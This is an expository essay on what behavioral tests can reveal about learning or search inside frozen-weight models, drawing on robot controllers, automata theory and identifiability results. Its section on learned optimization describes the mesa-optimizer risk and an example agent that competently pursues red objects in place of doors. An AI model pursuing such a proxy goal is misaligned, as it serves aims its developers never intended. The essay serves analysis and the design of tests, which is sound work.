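# Detecting internal adaptation in trained models from behavior alone

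## What internal adaptation is, and what an outside tester can see

Internal adaptation is a change in a trained model's behavior that comes from the model's own experience and suits it better to its present environment, with no change to its weights. Developers usually freeze the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, when training ends. Even with frozen weights, many models carry information from one moment to the next, and that information can alter their behavior.

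Suppose a drone's controller is a small neural network with frozen weights. A tester hangs an unusually heavy load from the drone and has it lift off and hover ten times. It sags and swings on the first attempt but rises cleanly on the tenth. The tester sees only the sensor readings that go into the network and the motor commands that come out. What does the improvement show about the inside of the network?

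In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one walking controller on about 100,000 simulated robot bodies, then ran it with frozen weights on a two-legged robot that had no ankle motors. The robot fell on its first trial. On the third, it walked stably and withstood pushes and added weight. In simulation, five seconds of practice raised the controller's score on a robot of this type from 0.87 to 0.96, where 1 means reaching the target. Each score comes from 1,000 randomized environments, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. On Spot, a four-legged robot, the score was 1.00 both before and after practice. When a controller succeeds immediately, a tester can't measure any improvement, even if the controller is adapting internally.

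### Five claims

The ten attempts might tempt a tester to make any of the following claims, which assert more and more about the inside of the network:

1. The output depends on past inputs as well as the present one.
2. Behavior improves with experience.
3. The model stores an estimate of its environment, such as the mass of the load.
4. The model runs a learning procedure, which updates an estimate or a rule from data.
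5. The model runs a search, which generates candidate actions or plans, compares them and picks one.

History dependence and improvement are properties of behavior that a careful tester can establish from outside, while a stored estimate, a learning procedure and a search are internal mechanisms. A system can have a later item on this list without having all the earlier ones. For example, a chess program that wipes its memory after every move searches without learning anything.

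Even if the drone improves, a tester needs an argument that experience caused the improvement. Suppose training taught the network to raise thrust a little on each attempt, up to the level that suits a typical heavy load. The drone would then improve over ten attempts with such a load, even though its earlier errors had no effect on the later attempts. A test with a light load would reveal this, because the drone would overshoot more each time.

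A stored estimate need not come from learning. If a sensor reports the load's mass during the first lift, the network can store that number and apply a response it already acquired in training. A model can also use its history for purposes that have little to do with the load. *RoVerFly* (2025) describes a drone controller that receives a record of its recent inputs and outputs. With 0.2 kg hanging on a one-meter cable, tracking error fell from 0.075 m to 0.054 m as the record grew from zero steps to ten. With no payload, it fell from 0.021 m to 0.010 m, a larger proportional drop. Perhaps the record helped the controller detect that it had no load, but it may equally have helped with delays or motion that a single reading does not capture.

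Two networks can also behave alike but differ internally. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports 20 paired experiments in which networks with different training histories were then trained on the same final data. Most pairs came to behave alike, but a measurable difference in their internal representations remained, even after 50,000 further updates in a stress test. Networks with different representations may still use the same algorithm, so this result is only suggestive for the drone. Proofs about what input-output data can determine provide stronger evidence.

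### Memory and access

A model's hidden state is what it carries from one step to the next. In a recurrent network, which feeds part of its own output back into itself, the hidden state is a short list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most language models, instead stores a context made up of recent inputs and the intermediate results it computed from them. LocoFormer is a transformer that keeps its context after a fall, so the failed trial is still available when the next one begins. In a six-layer version running at 50 steps a second, the context reaches back about 18 seconds at most.

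How much a tester can conclude depends on which of three levels of access they have. With black-box access, the tester chooses inputs and sees outputs. State access also lets the tester reset or replace the model's memory, but not read it. White-box access lets the tester read and change the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes.

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, give an example at each grade. Their drone controller has only 2,084 parameters and a hidden layer of 16 units. In tests from outside, they rested a tool on the flying drone and saw no lasting loss of height, and they loaded a drone with 1.2 kg of water bottles and it still hovered. They used state access to reset the hidden state every time they activated the controller, including once in mid-air at 4.5 meters per second. The drone recovered, so the information the controller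 needed about that drone was either already in its weights or acquired within moments.

They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the hidden-state values, to predict each simulated drone's thrust-to-weight ratio. On data held back from the fitting, the probe accounted for about 95% of the variation, and its estimate improved as a flight went on. This is direct evidence that the controller stores an estimate of the ratio, which flight recordings alone cannot provide. It is weaker evidence that the controller *uses* the estimate. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that a probe may pick up a quantity that the network never uses, or one that merely correlates with it.

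Access to the hidden state alone would make the ten-attempt test more informative. The tester could repeat the series, clearing the hidden state after every attempt. If the tenth attempt is now as bad as the first, the earlier improvement depended on the hidden state. If the drone still gets better, something else is causing the improvement, perhaps the motors warming up.

Whether adaptation counts as internal also depends on where one draws the boundary of the model. *RoboAda* (2026) describes a program that sits outside a frozen robot policy and corrects its commands. The program fits three competing hypotheses to the robot's motion: the robot is unchanged, it scales and offsets every command, or its response depends on its state, as when a payload appears in its grip. One test used a hidden 35-newton payload. Somebody watching only the robot would see adaptation and could easily credit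 it to the policy, which had not adapted.

### Fixed and adaptive controllers

Control engineers faced this problem long before anyone trained a neural network to fly. They call the system being controlled the plant, which for the drone is the airframe, motors and load together. The controller is the rule that turns measurements into commands. A feedback controller compares the measured height with the desired height and acts on the difference, so it can correct errors without information about their cause.

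A robust controller is a fixed rule that works acceptably over a range of plants. An adaptive controller adjusts its own rule from the data it meets. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) compares them on a simulated plant whose natural frequency, the rate at which it tends to oscillate, drops from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through the run. An ordinary controller tuned to the original plant performs badly after the change. The robust controller is slightly slower from the start but stays acceptable. The adaptive controller performs badly for a while, a period called the "adaptation transient", and then recovers roughly its original performance. The drone's first few attempts look very much like an adaptation transient.

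Unfortunately a fixed rule can produce the same curve. Many industrial controllers contain an integral term, a running total of past errors that feeds into the command. Suppose the total survives from one attempt to the next. Let $w$ be the extra thrust the load requires and $z_n$ the correction in memory at attempt $n$, so that the error is $e_n = w - z_n$. After each attempt the controller adds a fraction $g$ of the error to the correction:

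$$z_{n+1} = z_n + g\,e_n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_n = (1-g)^{n-1}\,w \quad \text{if } z_1 = 0.$$

With $g = 0.3$, the error on the tenth attempt is about 4% of the error on the first. Few engineers would call this controller adaptive, since its rule never changes. Yet the update is exactly a step of gradient descent (the method that trains neural networks) on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-z)^2$, and $z$ converges on the load. The controller can correctly be described either as a fixed rule with a single remembered number or as a very small learning procedure. A drone with an integral term would also show no lasting loss of height with a tool resting on it, which is why Eschmann and colleagues needed the probe as well as that observation.

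Researchers have disagreed about what "adaptive" means since the field began. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the engineering use of the term to 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Within a few years there were many rival definitions, which differed on what was adapting, in response to what, on what time scale and from whose viewpoint.

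An early encyclopaedia article, *Adaptive Control Theory*, sorted definitions of adaptation into structural and behavioral ones. Under the structural definition, an adaptive controller has two levels, an upper one that selects a control policy and a lower one that carries it out. This definition depends on what counts as a policy, since even a simple servo qualifies if each fixed output voltage counts as a separate one. Under the behavioral definition, the tester repeats a task and checks whether performance eventually becomes satisfactory and stays so. A controller can pass this test by being good at everything from the start, in which case the article calls it "just a very good, but static, controller". One remedy is to require that the controller fail at first and succeed later. A stricter one, which the article credits to Martens, uses two tasks that no single policy can satisfy, so a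 controller that masters each in turn must have changed.

Even the stricter test does not identify the mechanism, because a look-up table can switch policies too. Autopilots on commercial jets choose their settings from a table according to speed and altitude. Landau and colleagues do not count such a scheme as fully adaptive, since nothing in it checks whether the new settings worked. A frozen network might hold a similar table, with an entry for heavy loads.

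Frozen weights do not rule out internal adaptation. In the equation $\dot{x} = ax$, the rate $a$ is a parameter. If $a$ is unknown and may drift, an engineer can treat it as a second state variable, which gives $\dot{x}_1 = x_1 x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2 = v$, where $x_1 = x$, $x_2 = a$, and $v$ is a random drift. Similarly, a network can keep adjustable settings in its hidden state and the rule for adjusting them in its weights.

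### Optimizers inside trained models

The question took its present form in AI safety with *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. When training produces a model that is also an optimizer, the paper calls the result mesa-optimization, from a Greek word for "below", and the model a mesa-optimizer. The term refers to the whole network, not a separate agent inside it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still uses the concept in this sense, both for models that learn to predict the next word and for agents that learn from reward.

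Under this definition, behavior alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no search, because its designer already did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that researchers would struggle to tell whether any particular model was a mesa-optimizer, because they had limited means of interpreting neural networks and no general and precise definition of "optimizer".

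The second reason has been hard to eliminate. Some writers use "optimization" and "search" for a pattern in behavior. NicholasKees and janus quote a popular definition of this type by Alex Flint, in which an optimizing system moves predictably toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances. A drone and its surroundings qualify if the drone returns to its hover after a shove, whichever competent controller it uses. Other writers use "search" only for computation that generates candidates, evaluates them and uses the results to narrow the options. NicholasKees and janus show why the behavioral idea does not apply inside a network. An image classifier narrows a huge range of possible pictures down to one label, layer by layer, but few people would call that search.

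People disagreed over the two usages in online arguments about recurrent agents that had learned, with frozen weights, to solve mazes and to pick the best of several slot machines. Some readers thought that an agent that finds maze exits quickly and reliably must be doing something that could fairly be called searching. Critics replied that the agent might have memorized good behavior in the training environment. They added that the best strategy for the slot machines requires keeping track of past payouts, so successful training was bound to produce an agent that did this, and its success was no evidence of search. They also objected that if every system that learns quickly counts as searching, then every generally capable agent is a mesa-optimizer by definition, and finding one is uninformative. This objection seems right, because the behavioral usage replaces the original question with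 an easier one, and a tester has something to discover only under the narrower usage.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a research training program, argues against expecting a separate optimizer module in current networks, though the narrower usage can suggest one. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights. To repeat one step of a search, the network would have to learn that step again in each layer that used it, which wastes space that shortcuts could use better. The post compares the likely result to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on habits shaped by years of deliberate search and looks ahead little or not at all. On this view, mesa-optimization comes in degrees, and present models already do some of it in a messy, distributed way.

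Commenters on the post objected that a network can fit many functions into the same layers, so it may have room for the repetition. One expected a sufficiently deep network to learn a textbook algorithm for small packing problems. The argument also covers only a single pass. A recurrent controller applies the same weights at every step, and a language model that writes out its reasoning runs a new pass for each word. According to the post, more recurrence would reopen the question.

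If the post is even partly right, a network may not fit clearly into either category of a test that returns "search" or "no search". The candidates in a search may also be hard to recognize. NicholasKees and janus observe that strong chess players think in groups of pieces and in threats to be met, so a learned search might never list complete moves. The proposal to compare a model's behavior on easy and hard inputs is attractive partly because it does not require the tester to recognize a candidate.

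### Why the mechanism matters

Whether a network stores responses or learns and searches affects what it will do in situations its training did not include. A network that holds a table of responses can only apply one of them, while a network that learns or searches can produce behavior that nobody has seen from it. When Liu and colleagues cut off a robot's lower legs, a condition absent from training, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds and then began to walk on its knees with large thigh swings.

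Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect more of this as training grows more varied. Suppose training has a total effort $P$ to spend on $N$ situations, each of which needs a different policy. It can tune a response to each one in advance, or spend $f(x)$ on a model able to do an amount $x$ of optimizing for itself in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then receives

$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

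Setting the derivative to zero gives $f'(x) = N$. If $f'(x)$ increases with $x$, a larger $N$ favors a model that does more of the work while it runs. They call this a toy model, and it makes the strong assumption that situations have nothing in common. Still, training on 100,000 robot bodies is a step toward the many distinct situations it describes.

Knee-walking was welcome, but new behavior can also serve the wrong goal. In another example from the same paper, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and either would earn perfect scores in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, an agent that seeks doors goes to the door, while one that seeks red things goes just as competently to the red objects.

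## What input-output records can and cannot determine

A property of a system is identifiable if no two systems that differ in it produce the same observable data. A tester can therefore prove from outside that the drone's network learns only if every network that does not learn would behave differently in some test. Whether this is so depends on which alternatives the tester must consider, and mathematicians have worked it out exactly for several kinds of system.

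### Finite machines

A finite-state machine has a fixed set of states. Each state produces an output, and each input moves the machine from its current state to the next. Two states are indistinguishable if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. No test can separate such states, so input-output records can reveal at most a simplified machine that merges them.

In 1956 Edward Moore published *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, which showed that even distinguishable states can defeat a tester. A machine with four states is enough:

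| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For each pair of states in this machine, some test can tell them apart. Input 0 separates state 1 from state 2, because the next output is 1 from state 1 and 0 from state 2. Input 1 separates state 1 from state 3 in the same way. But a tester with only one copy of the machine, starting in state 1, can't make both comparisons. If they begin with input 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and no later test can tell which one the machine started in. If they begin with input 1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, and the same problem arises.

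State access solves this problem because the tester can apply input 0, restore the original memory without reading it, and then apply input 1.

The number of states matters even more. If a machine has $r$ states, all distinguishable, then $r-1$ inputs are enough to separate any two of them, and the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* article *Automata, experiments with* notes that this bound is the best possible. Suppose a tester knows that the real machine has at most $n$ states and compares it with a candidate description that also has at most $n$. Together, the two form a single machine with at most $2n$ states, so if they ever behave differently, some sequence of at most $2n-1$ inputs will reveal it. For $n = 10$ and two possible inputs, a tester who can reset the machine can learn its complete behavior by trying all 524,288 sequences of 19 inputs.

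This guarantee requires a limit on the number of states. Suppose a controller has passed every possible test of up to 1,000 steps. A machine with enough additional states could count its inputs, pass the same tests, and change its behavior at step 1,001. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics reports that no algorithm can decipher every machine with an unknown number of states, although a large share of such machines can still be deciphered. Rivest and Schapire (1994), in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, recount E. M. Gold's proof that a tester who keeps experimenting and revising a guess will eventually settle on the right machine but will never know it is right. A tester who knows the number of states in advance and can reset the machine can finish in finite time.

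Rivest and Schapire warn that without a reset, a tester will eventually drive some machines into a group of states they cannot leave, and can then learn only about that group. They add that choosing the inputs matters, because finding the smallest machine that fits a passively collected record is a very hard computational problem.

A network on a digital computer has finitely many states, so there is always a bound on their number, but it is far too large to use. The drone controller that Eschmann and colleagues trained has a hidden layer of 16 units. If each value takes 32 bits, the memory has $2^{512}$ possible states, and nobody can run a test long enough to cover them. A tester therefore has to assume that the network has some structure that makes a shorter test sufficient.

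Such assumptions can make even a very large machine learnable. Rivest and Schapire wrote a program that inferred the structure of a machine based on Rubik's Cube, with about $10^{19}$ states, in about two minutes on a small computer of the time, while visiting only a tiny fraction of the states. The program kept track of tests rather than states, where a test is a series of actions followed by one observation. Two tests are equivalent if they give the same result from every state. In a simpler example, a robot sees only the leftmost bit of a 10-bit register and can flip that bit or rotate the register. The register has 1,024 states but only 20 classes of equivalent tests, one for each bit and one for each bit's opposite.

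Even complete knowledge of the register's behavior does not determine which of two quite different machines produces it. One is a list of 1,024 states with no internal parts. The other stores 20 predictions, one for each class of test, and every action only copies values from one prediction to another. Rivest and Schapire proved that machines of these two kinds can always simulate each other. An engineer who opened the machine with 20 values could reasonably report that it stores predictions, but would find no predictions in the list of states.

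### Linear systems and changes of coordinates

A realization is an internal description that reproduces a given behavior. Realization theory is the study of which realizations a behavior has and how they differ. In *Realization theory of recurrent neural networks and rational systems*, Defourneau and Petreczky (2019) describe the theory as an idealized version of system identification, with infinite data and no modeling error. A real tester will also face any ambiguity that remains under these conditions.

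The theory is most complete for linear systems, which have the form

$$x' = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx.$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers in memory, $u$ is the input, $y$ is the output, and $x'$ is the memory one step later. (In continuous time $x'$ is a rate of change, and the algebra is the same.) Now choose any invertible matrix $T$ and describe the memory by new numbers $\bar{x}$, with $x = T\bar{x}$. Substitution gives

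$$\bar{x}' = T^{-1}AT\,\bar{x} + T^{-1}B\,u, \qquad y = CT\,\bar{x}.$$

This system has different internal numbers and different update rules, but it produces the same output for every input.

A small example shows how much this can change the story about the inside. The first machine is an estimator. It keeps a smoothed reading $p$ of its input and an estimate $q$, which moves a fifth of the way toward $p$ at each step:

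$$p' = 0.5p + 0.5u, \qquad q' = q + 0.2\,(p - q), \qquad y = q.$$

The second machine is a pair of filters. Each adds the new input to a fading total of past inputs, and neither affects the other:

$$r' = 0.8r + u, \qquad s' = 0.5s + u, \qquad y = \tfrac{1}{3}(r - s).$$

If both start with empty memories and receive a constant input of 1, they go through these values:

| Step | $p$ | $q$ | Estimator's output | $r$ | $s$ | Filters' output |
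|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 2.44 | 1.75 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 2.952 | 1.875 | 0.359 |
| Long run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The outputs also agree for every other input, because $p = s/2$ and $q = (r-s)/3$ at all times. But only the estimator has a variable that approaches the true input by correcting its own error. The two numbers in the filters approach 5 and 2.

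A linear probe like the one Eschmann and colleagues fitted would still find the estimate in both machines, since $(r-s)/3$ is a weighted sum of the filters' values. The memories also fade at the same rates in both, 0.8 and 0.5, because $A$ and $T^{-1}AT$ always have the same eigenvalues. A tester can recover these rates from inputs and outputs, but not the rule "move toward the reading by a fifth of the gap".

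A linear realization is minimal, meaning that no other realization of the same behavior has fewer variables, exactly when it is reachable and observable. It is reachable if suitable inputs can bring its memory to any value, and observable if any two different memories lead to different outputs under some input. The estimator meets both conditions. Two inputs can set $p$ and $q$ to any pair of values, and both values can be calculated from two successive outputs, $q$ and then $0.8q + 0.2p$. Any two minimal realizations of the same linear behavior differ only by some matrix $T$.

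A realization that is not minimal can contain almost any computation that doesn't affect its output. Suppose we add a third variable $m$ to the pair of filters, with $m' = m + 0.1(u - m)$, and leave it out of the output. The machine now learns the average of its input, but no black-box test can reveal this. A trained network could likewise contain a learner or planner that has no effect on its behavior. Testers may not mind, but it means that a black-box record can never prove that a network contains no learning.

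### When behavior determines the weights

Nonlinearity removes most of the freedom to change a neural network's internal coordinates without changing its outputs. For example, suppose a single neuron has output $y = c\tanh(bu)$, where $\tanh$ maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the neuron were linear, with $y = cbu$, a tester could recover only the product $cb$, so $b=1, c=2$ would look the same as $b=2, c=1$. With $\tanh$, the two choices give nearly equal outputs for small inputs, but at $u = 3$ one gives 1.99 and the other 1.00. If two such neurons agree for all inputs, their first and third derivatives at zero must match, so they have the same $cb$ and the same $cb^3$. They must then have the same $b^2$, so $b$ can differ only in sign.

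Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, extended this argument to whole recurrent networks in continuous time. A companion paper, *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, covers networks that run in steps, as most trained controllers do. The discrete-time theorem makes these assumptions:

- Both networks have the form $x' = Dx + \sigma(Ax + Bu)$, $y = Cx$, where $D$ is diagonal and the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately. They use the same $\sigma$ and start at $x = 0$.
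- The function $\sigma$ is smooth and odd, so that $\sigma(-v) = -\sigma(v)$. At zero it has a nonzero slope and infinitely many nonzero derivatives, and far from zero it flattens out. The function $\tanh$ qualifies.
- Every neuron receives some input directly and contributes directly to some output. No two neurons have the same input weights, even after a change of sign.
- Inputs can bring the simplified linear system $x' = (A+D)x + Bu$ to any state.

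Under these assumptions, two networks produce the same outputs for every input sequence only if they have the same number of neurons and the same weights, up to reordering the neurons and flipping the sign of all the weights into and out of a neuron. These changes give $2^n n!$ equivalent versions of a network with $n$ neurons, or about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ for 16 neurons. The assumptions about weights are generic, meaning that they hold for almost every choice of weights.

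This result implies that, within this class of networks, behavior determines the algorithm, because behavior determines the weights and the weights determine the algorithm. Two networks in the class therefore cannot behave identically if one learns and the other does not. This seems to contradict everything above.

A tester who does not know a system's internals cannot justify assuming that it is a network of this form, and systems outside this class can produce the same behavior. Defourneau and Petreczky show how to build such a system for continuous-time networks whose inputs take finitely many values. Because the derivative of $\tanh$ is $1 - \tanh^2$, the system can store the value of each $\tanh$ as an extra memory variable and update it using only addition and multiplication. Their construction turns a network of 16 neurons with ten possible input values into a system of 176 variables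 that never computes $\tanh$.

The theorem does not extend even to all neural networks. Many modern networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's output, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same behavior. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes further symmetries, some of them continuous, that arise only when layers feed into one another. It also constructs feed-forward networks in which every pair of neighboring layers is identifiable but the whole network is not.

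The theorem also assumes exact outputs for every input sequence, but real records are finite and noisy. For example, two neurons with input weights of 1 and 1.001 satisfy the assumptions, but distinguishing their contributions would require extremely precise measurements.

The starting state is another obstacle, because the theorem starts both networks at zero. A tester may encounter a controller that is already running, or a chatbot whose developer has already given it a hidden prompt. In *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992), Albertini and Sontag studied when a tester who knows the weights can work out the state. Nonlinearity helps here too. For example, two neurons might each remember their own value perfectly, with an output equal to their sum. In a linear system, the memories (1, 0) and (0, 1) always give the same output when they receive the same inputs. If the neurons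 use $\tanh$ and have input weights of 1 and 2, an input of 1 produces outputs of 1.93 and 1.76, so the tester can tell the two memories apart.

Even if all of this works and the tester recovers every weight, they must still find out what the weights compute, just as a developer with the weights on file would. The theorem turns a black-box problem into a white-box problem, which may be easier to solve. Eschmann and colleagues had all 2,084 parameters of their controller and still needed a probe to find its estimate of the thrust-to-weight ratio.

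### Unrolling a recurrent network

A simple construction gives every recurrent network a twin with a different structure. Suppose a network updates its hidden state by $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, u_t)$ and produces the output $y_t = G(h_t)$. Substituting each step into the next gives

$$y_3 = G\big(F(F(F(h_0, u_1), u_2), u_3)\big).$$

One can build this formula as a feed-forward network, in which signals only move forward. The network contains three copies of $F$ in sequence instead of using one $F$ three times. *Neural network models and deep learning* (2019), an introduction for biologists, describes the general method, in which each layer stands for one time step, all layers have the same weights, and the depth must match the number of steps. Programmers routinely unroll networks this way to train them.

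For a test of $T$ steps, the twin gives exactly the same outputs as the original. It is also fairly small. Liu and colleagues' walking controller has a context of about 900 steps. Unrolling the much smaller drone controller for that many steps would take 900 copies of its 2,084 parameters, or about 1.9 million numbers, which is few for a modern network.

After unrolling, each layer of the twin computes the same values that the original computed at the matching step. If the original was updating an estimate, successive layers of the twin contain successive versions of that estimate. One can therefore infer little about learning from whether a network is recurrent or feed-forward. Feed-forward networks can also be made equivalent to recurrent ones. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) discusses work by Liao and Poggio on residual networks, a common feed-forward design for recognizing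 images. When Liao and Poggio forced the layers to share weights, the networks became formally equivalent to recurrent ones and performed about as well as before.

Replacing the network with a table that lists the right output for every possible input history removes the algorithm as well as the loop. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) compares such a table with a recurrent machine, an unrolled version of that machine, and a recording that replays the outputs from a single run. The recording fails as soon as the tester changes the input, so black-box access, which lets the tester choose inputs, reveals more than passive observation. The table passes every test up to its maximum length, but its size grows exponentially with that length. With two possible inputs at each step, it needs about two million entries for histories of up to 20 steps and about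 $10^{271}$ for histories of up to 900.

Consciousness researchers have argued at length over the same construction. Some theories hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. Integrated information theory, for instance, assigns a system a number, $\varphi$, which is zero for every feed-forward network, and holds that such networks are never conscious. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, objected with four premises:

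1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field means measurements based on people's reports.
2. Every recurrent system has feed-forward equivalents with the same input-output function, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such systems unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers cannot treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because its basis in the brain is what they are trying to explain.

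They concluded that these theories are either false or outside science. They also showed how to make $\varphi$ as large as one likes without changing the outputs, by inserting a recurrent device that scrambles a signal and then a feed-forward network that unscrambles it.

Supporters of integrated information theory did not dispute the basic construction. *Consciousness* (2014), an earlier defense of the theory, already accepts that a feed-forward network can approximate any network with feedback if the computation has a maximum number of steps, though it will usually need many more connections. The limit on steps matters because an integral controller whose memory does not fade can carry a correction from the first second of a flight through any length of calm. A feed-forward twin with 900 layers loses that correction at step 901, so a longer test exposes it, but someone can always build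 a deeper twin that passes the longer test. If the original's memory fades by a fifth at each step, only about 0.001% of it remains after 50 steps, so noise would hide the difference between the original and a twin with a fairly short memory.

*When philosophical nuance matters* (Usher, Negro and colleagues, 2023) replies that the argument applies to algorithms as well as wiring, since behavior determines neither. For example, adding a number $n$ to a procedure's input and subtracting it again before continuing gives a different algorithm with the same outputs. Different methods of sorting a list are a more realistic example. If only behavior counted as evidence, theories about the algorithms in people's minds would therefore be unscientific too. Usher and colleagues consider this absurd, because cognitive scientists have made progress on such questions by using other kinds of evidence. They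 recommend combining behavior with brain measurements and first-person experience.

A tester with black-box access faces the problem that Usher and colleagues describe, because outputs alone do not determine the algorithm. But the fourth premise has no counterpart in the case of the drone. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, object that consciousness, as integrated information theory defines it, has no connection to anything measurable. Learning can be measured, so an engineer who opens the network and finds a procedure that updates an estimate has answered the question without having to settle a philosophical dispute. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, prove that for every recurrent network and any chosen test length, some feed-forward network produces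 the same outputs. They also show, for a small pair of such networks, that recording a single internal unit is enough to tell them apart.

### An adaptive controller as one fixed system

The distinction between fixed and adaptive controllers runs into the same problem. Suppose the drone responds to a command $v$ with a movement $y = av$, where $a$ is unknown and depends on the load. The controller wants a movement of $r$. It keeps an adjustable gain $\theta$ and uses these rules:

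$$v = \theta r, \qquad \theta' = \theta + \gamma\, r\,(r - y).$$

If the movement was too small, the gain goes up. With $a = 0.5$, $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and an initial gain of 1, the first four movements are 0.5, 0.625, 0.72 and 0.79, and the error shrinks by a quarter each time. Control engineers would call this an adaptive controller.

Now write $s$ in place of $\theta$ and call it a state:

$$v = sr, \qquad s' = s + \gamma\, r\,(r - y).$$

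This is a fixed system. Its equations never change, and everything that happens to it is a movement of its state. The same relabeling works for any adaptive controller, however complicated. If a controller has ordinary memory $x$ and adjustable parameters $\theta$, one can combine them into a single larger state $s = (x, \theta)$. The rule for updating $x$ and the rule for updating $\theta$ then become two parts of one fixed rule,

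$$s' = F(s, u), \qquad \text{output} = H(s, u).$$

A frozen network has this form, where its weights define $F$ and $H$ and its hidden state is $s$. Input-output records cannot determine whether part of $s$ should be called a parameter, because the name does not affect any output.

Unrolling the controller gives a third version. After $n$ attempts, the next command is

$$v_{n+1} = r_{n+1}\Big(s_1 + \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,(r_i - y_i)\Big).$$

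A machine could log every past target and movement and recompute this formula from the log on each attempt. It would issue the same commands as the adaptive controller without storing a gain that changes between attempts.

Behavior can still rule out some simpler machines. In the pair of filters, an extra input of 1 always adds the same amount to later outputs, whatever came before. In the adaptive controller, past experience multiplies the response to a new target, so the same change in $r$ has a larger effect after practice with a heavy load. No linear system behaves like this, so a tester who observes the effect can reject every linear controller, including one with a plain integral term, which only adds a correction. The tester cannot reject the nonlinear fixed system with state $s$, because it is the same system as the adaptive controller, described differently.

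### Which claims survive

History dependence, one of the five claims about the drone that improved over ten attempts, holds however the drone's internals are described. If the same present input produces different outputs after different histories, the machine must carry something forward, whether as a hidden state, a signal still passing through the layers or a log. The tester can also work out the minimum amount of memory this requires. If flights with eight different loads leave the controller in eight conditions that later tests can distinguish, its memory must hold at least three bits. Improvement with experience also holds under any description, because it is a comparison between outputs, but the tester still needs controls to show that experience caused it.

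Input-output records only partly support the claim that the controller stores an estimate of the mass. If the controller behaves differently after a heavy load than after a light one, with everything else equal, then its memory contains information about the load in every possible realization. But the memory need not contain a variable that represents the mass. The information may be spread over several numbers, as in the pair of filters, or stored as raw data in a log.

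Without further assumptions, an input-output record can show that a machine learns only if learning means improvement with experience. By that definition, the adaptive controller, the log and the table all learn, since they all turn past data into better commands, and the tester has already established this. If learning means a particular procedure inside the machine, the record can't establish it, because a record that fits the procedure also fits machines that lack it.

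Search is harder still to establish because it need not leave anything in memory. A record of moves alone cannot distinguish a chess program that compares thousands of lines from a table that stores the program's move for every position. A tester can exclude the table only by arguing that the system could not contain it. Size is often reason enough, since a controller with 2,084 parameters cannot store $10^{271}$ entries. But such a controller can hold many compact rules that neither learn nor search, and these are the alternatives a tester has to consider.

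## What success across many environments implies about the inside

A tester can exclude some compact rules by requiring a controller to succeed in environments that call for opposite responses. Suppose $y$ is a drone's deviation from its target height, $u$ is the controller's command, and one step later the deviation is

$$y' = 1.2y + bu,$$

where $b$ is either 1 or −1. (A value of −1 might mean that somebody has wired the motors backwards.) With no command, the deviation grows by a fifth at each step. A controller with a fixed gain $k$ sends $u = -ky$, so $y' = (1.2 - bk)\,y$, and the deviation dies out only if $1.2 - bk$ lies between −1 and 1. If $b = 1$, this requires $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2. If $b = -1$, it requires $k$ between −2.2 and −0.2. The two ranges don't overlap, so a controller that succeeds in both environments cannot be using a fixed gain.

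At least three other designs succeed in both:

- **Switcher.** It stores two gains, 1.2 and −1.2. It starts with 1.2 and changes to the other whenever a step has made the deviation larger.
- **Estimator.** It starts with a gain of 1.2, works out $b = (y' - 1.2y)/u$ from the result, and then uses the gain $1.2/b$.
- **Memoryless rule.** Its gain depends only on the present size of $y$. The gain is 1.2 if the size is between 1 and 2.4, −1.2 if it is between 2.4 and 5.76, and so on, changing sign each time the size grows by a factor of 2.4.

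Starting from $y = 1$, they produce these deviations:

| Environment | Switcher | Estimator | Memoryless rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 1$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $b = -1$ | 1, 2.4, 0 | 1, 2.4, 0 | 1, 2.4, 0 |
| $b = -1$, second run | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 2.4, 0 |
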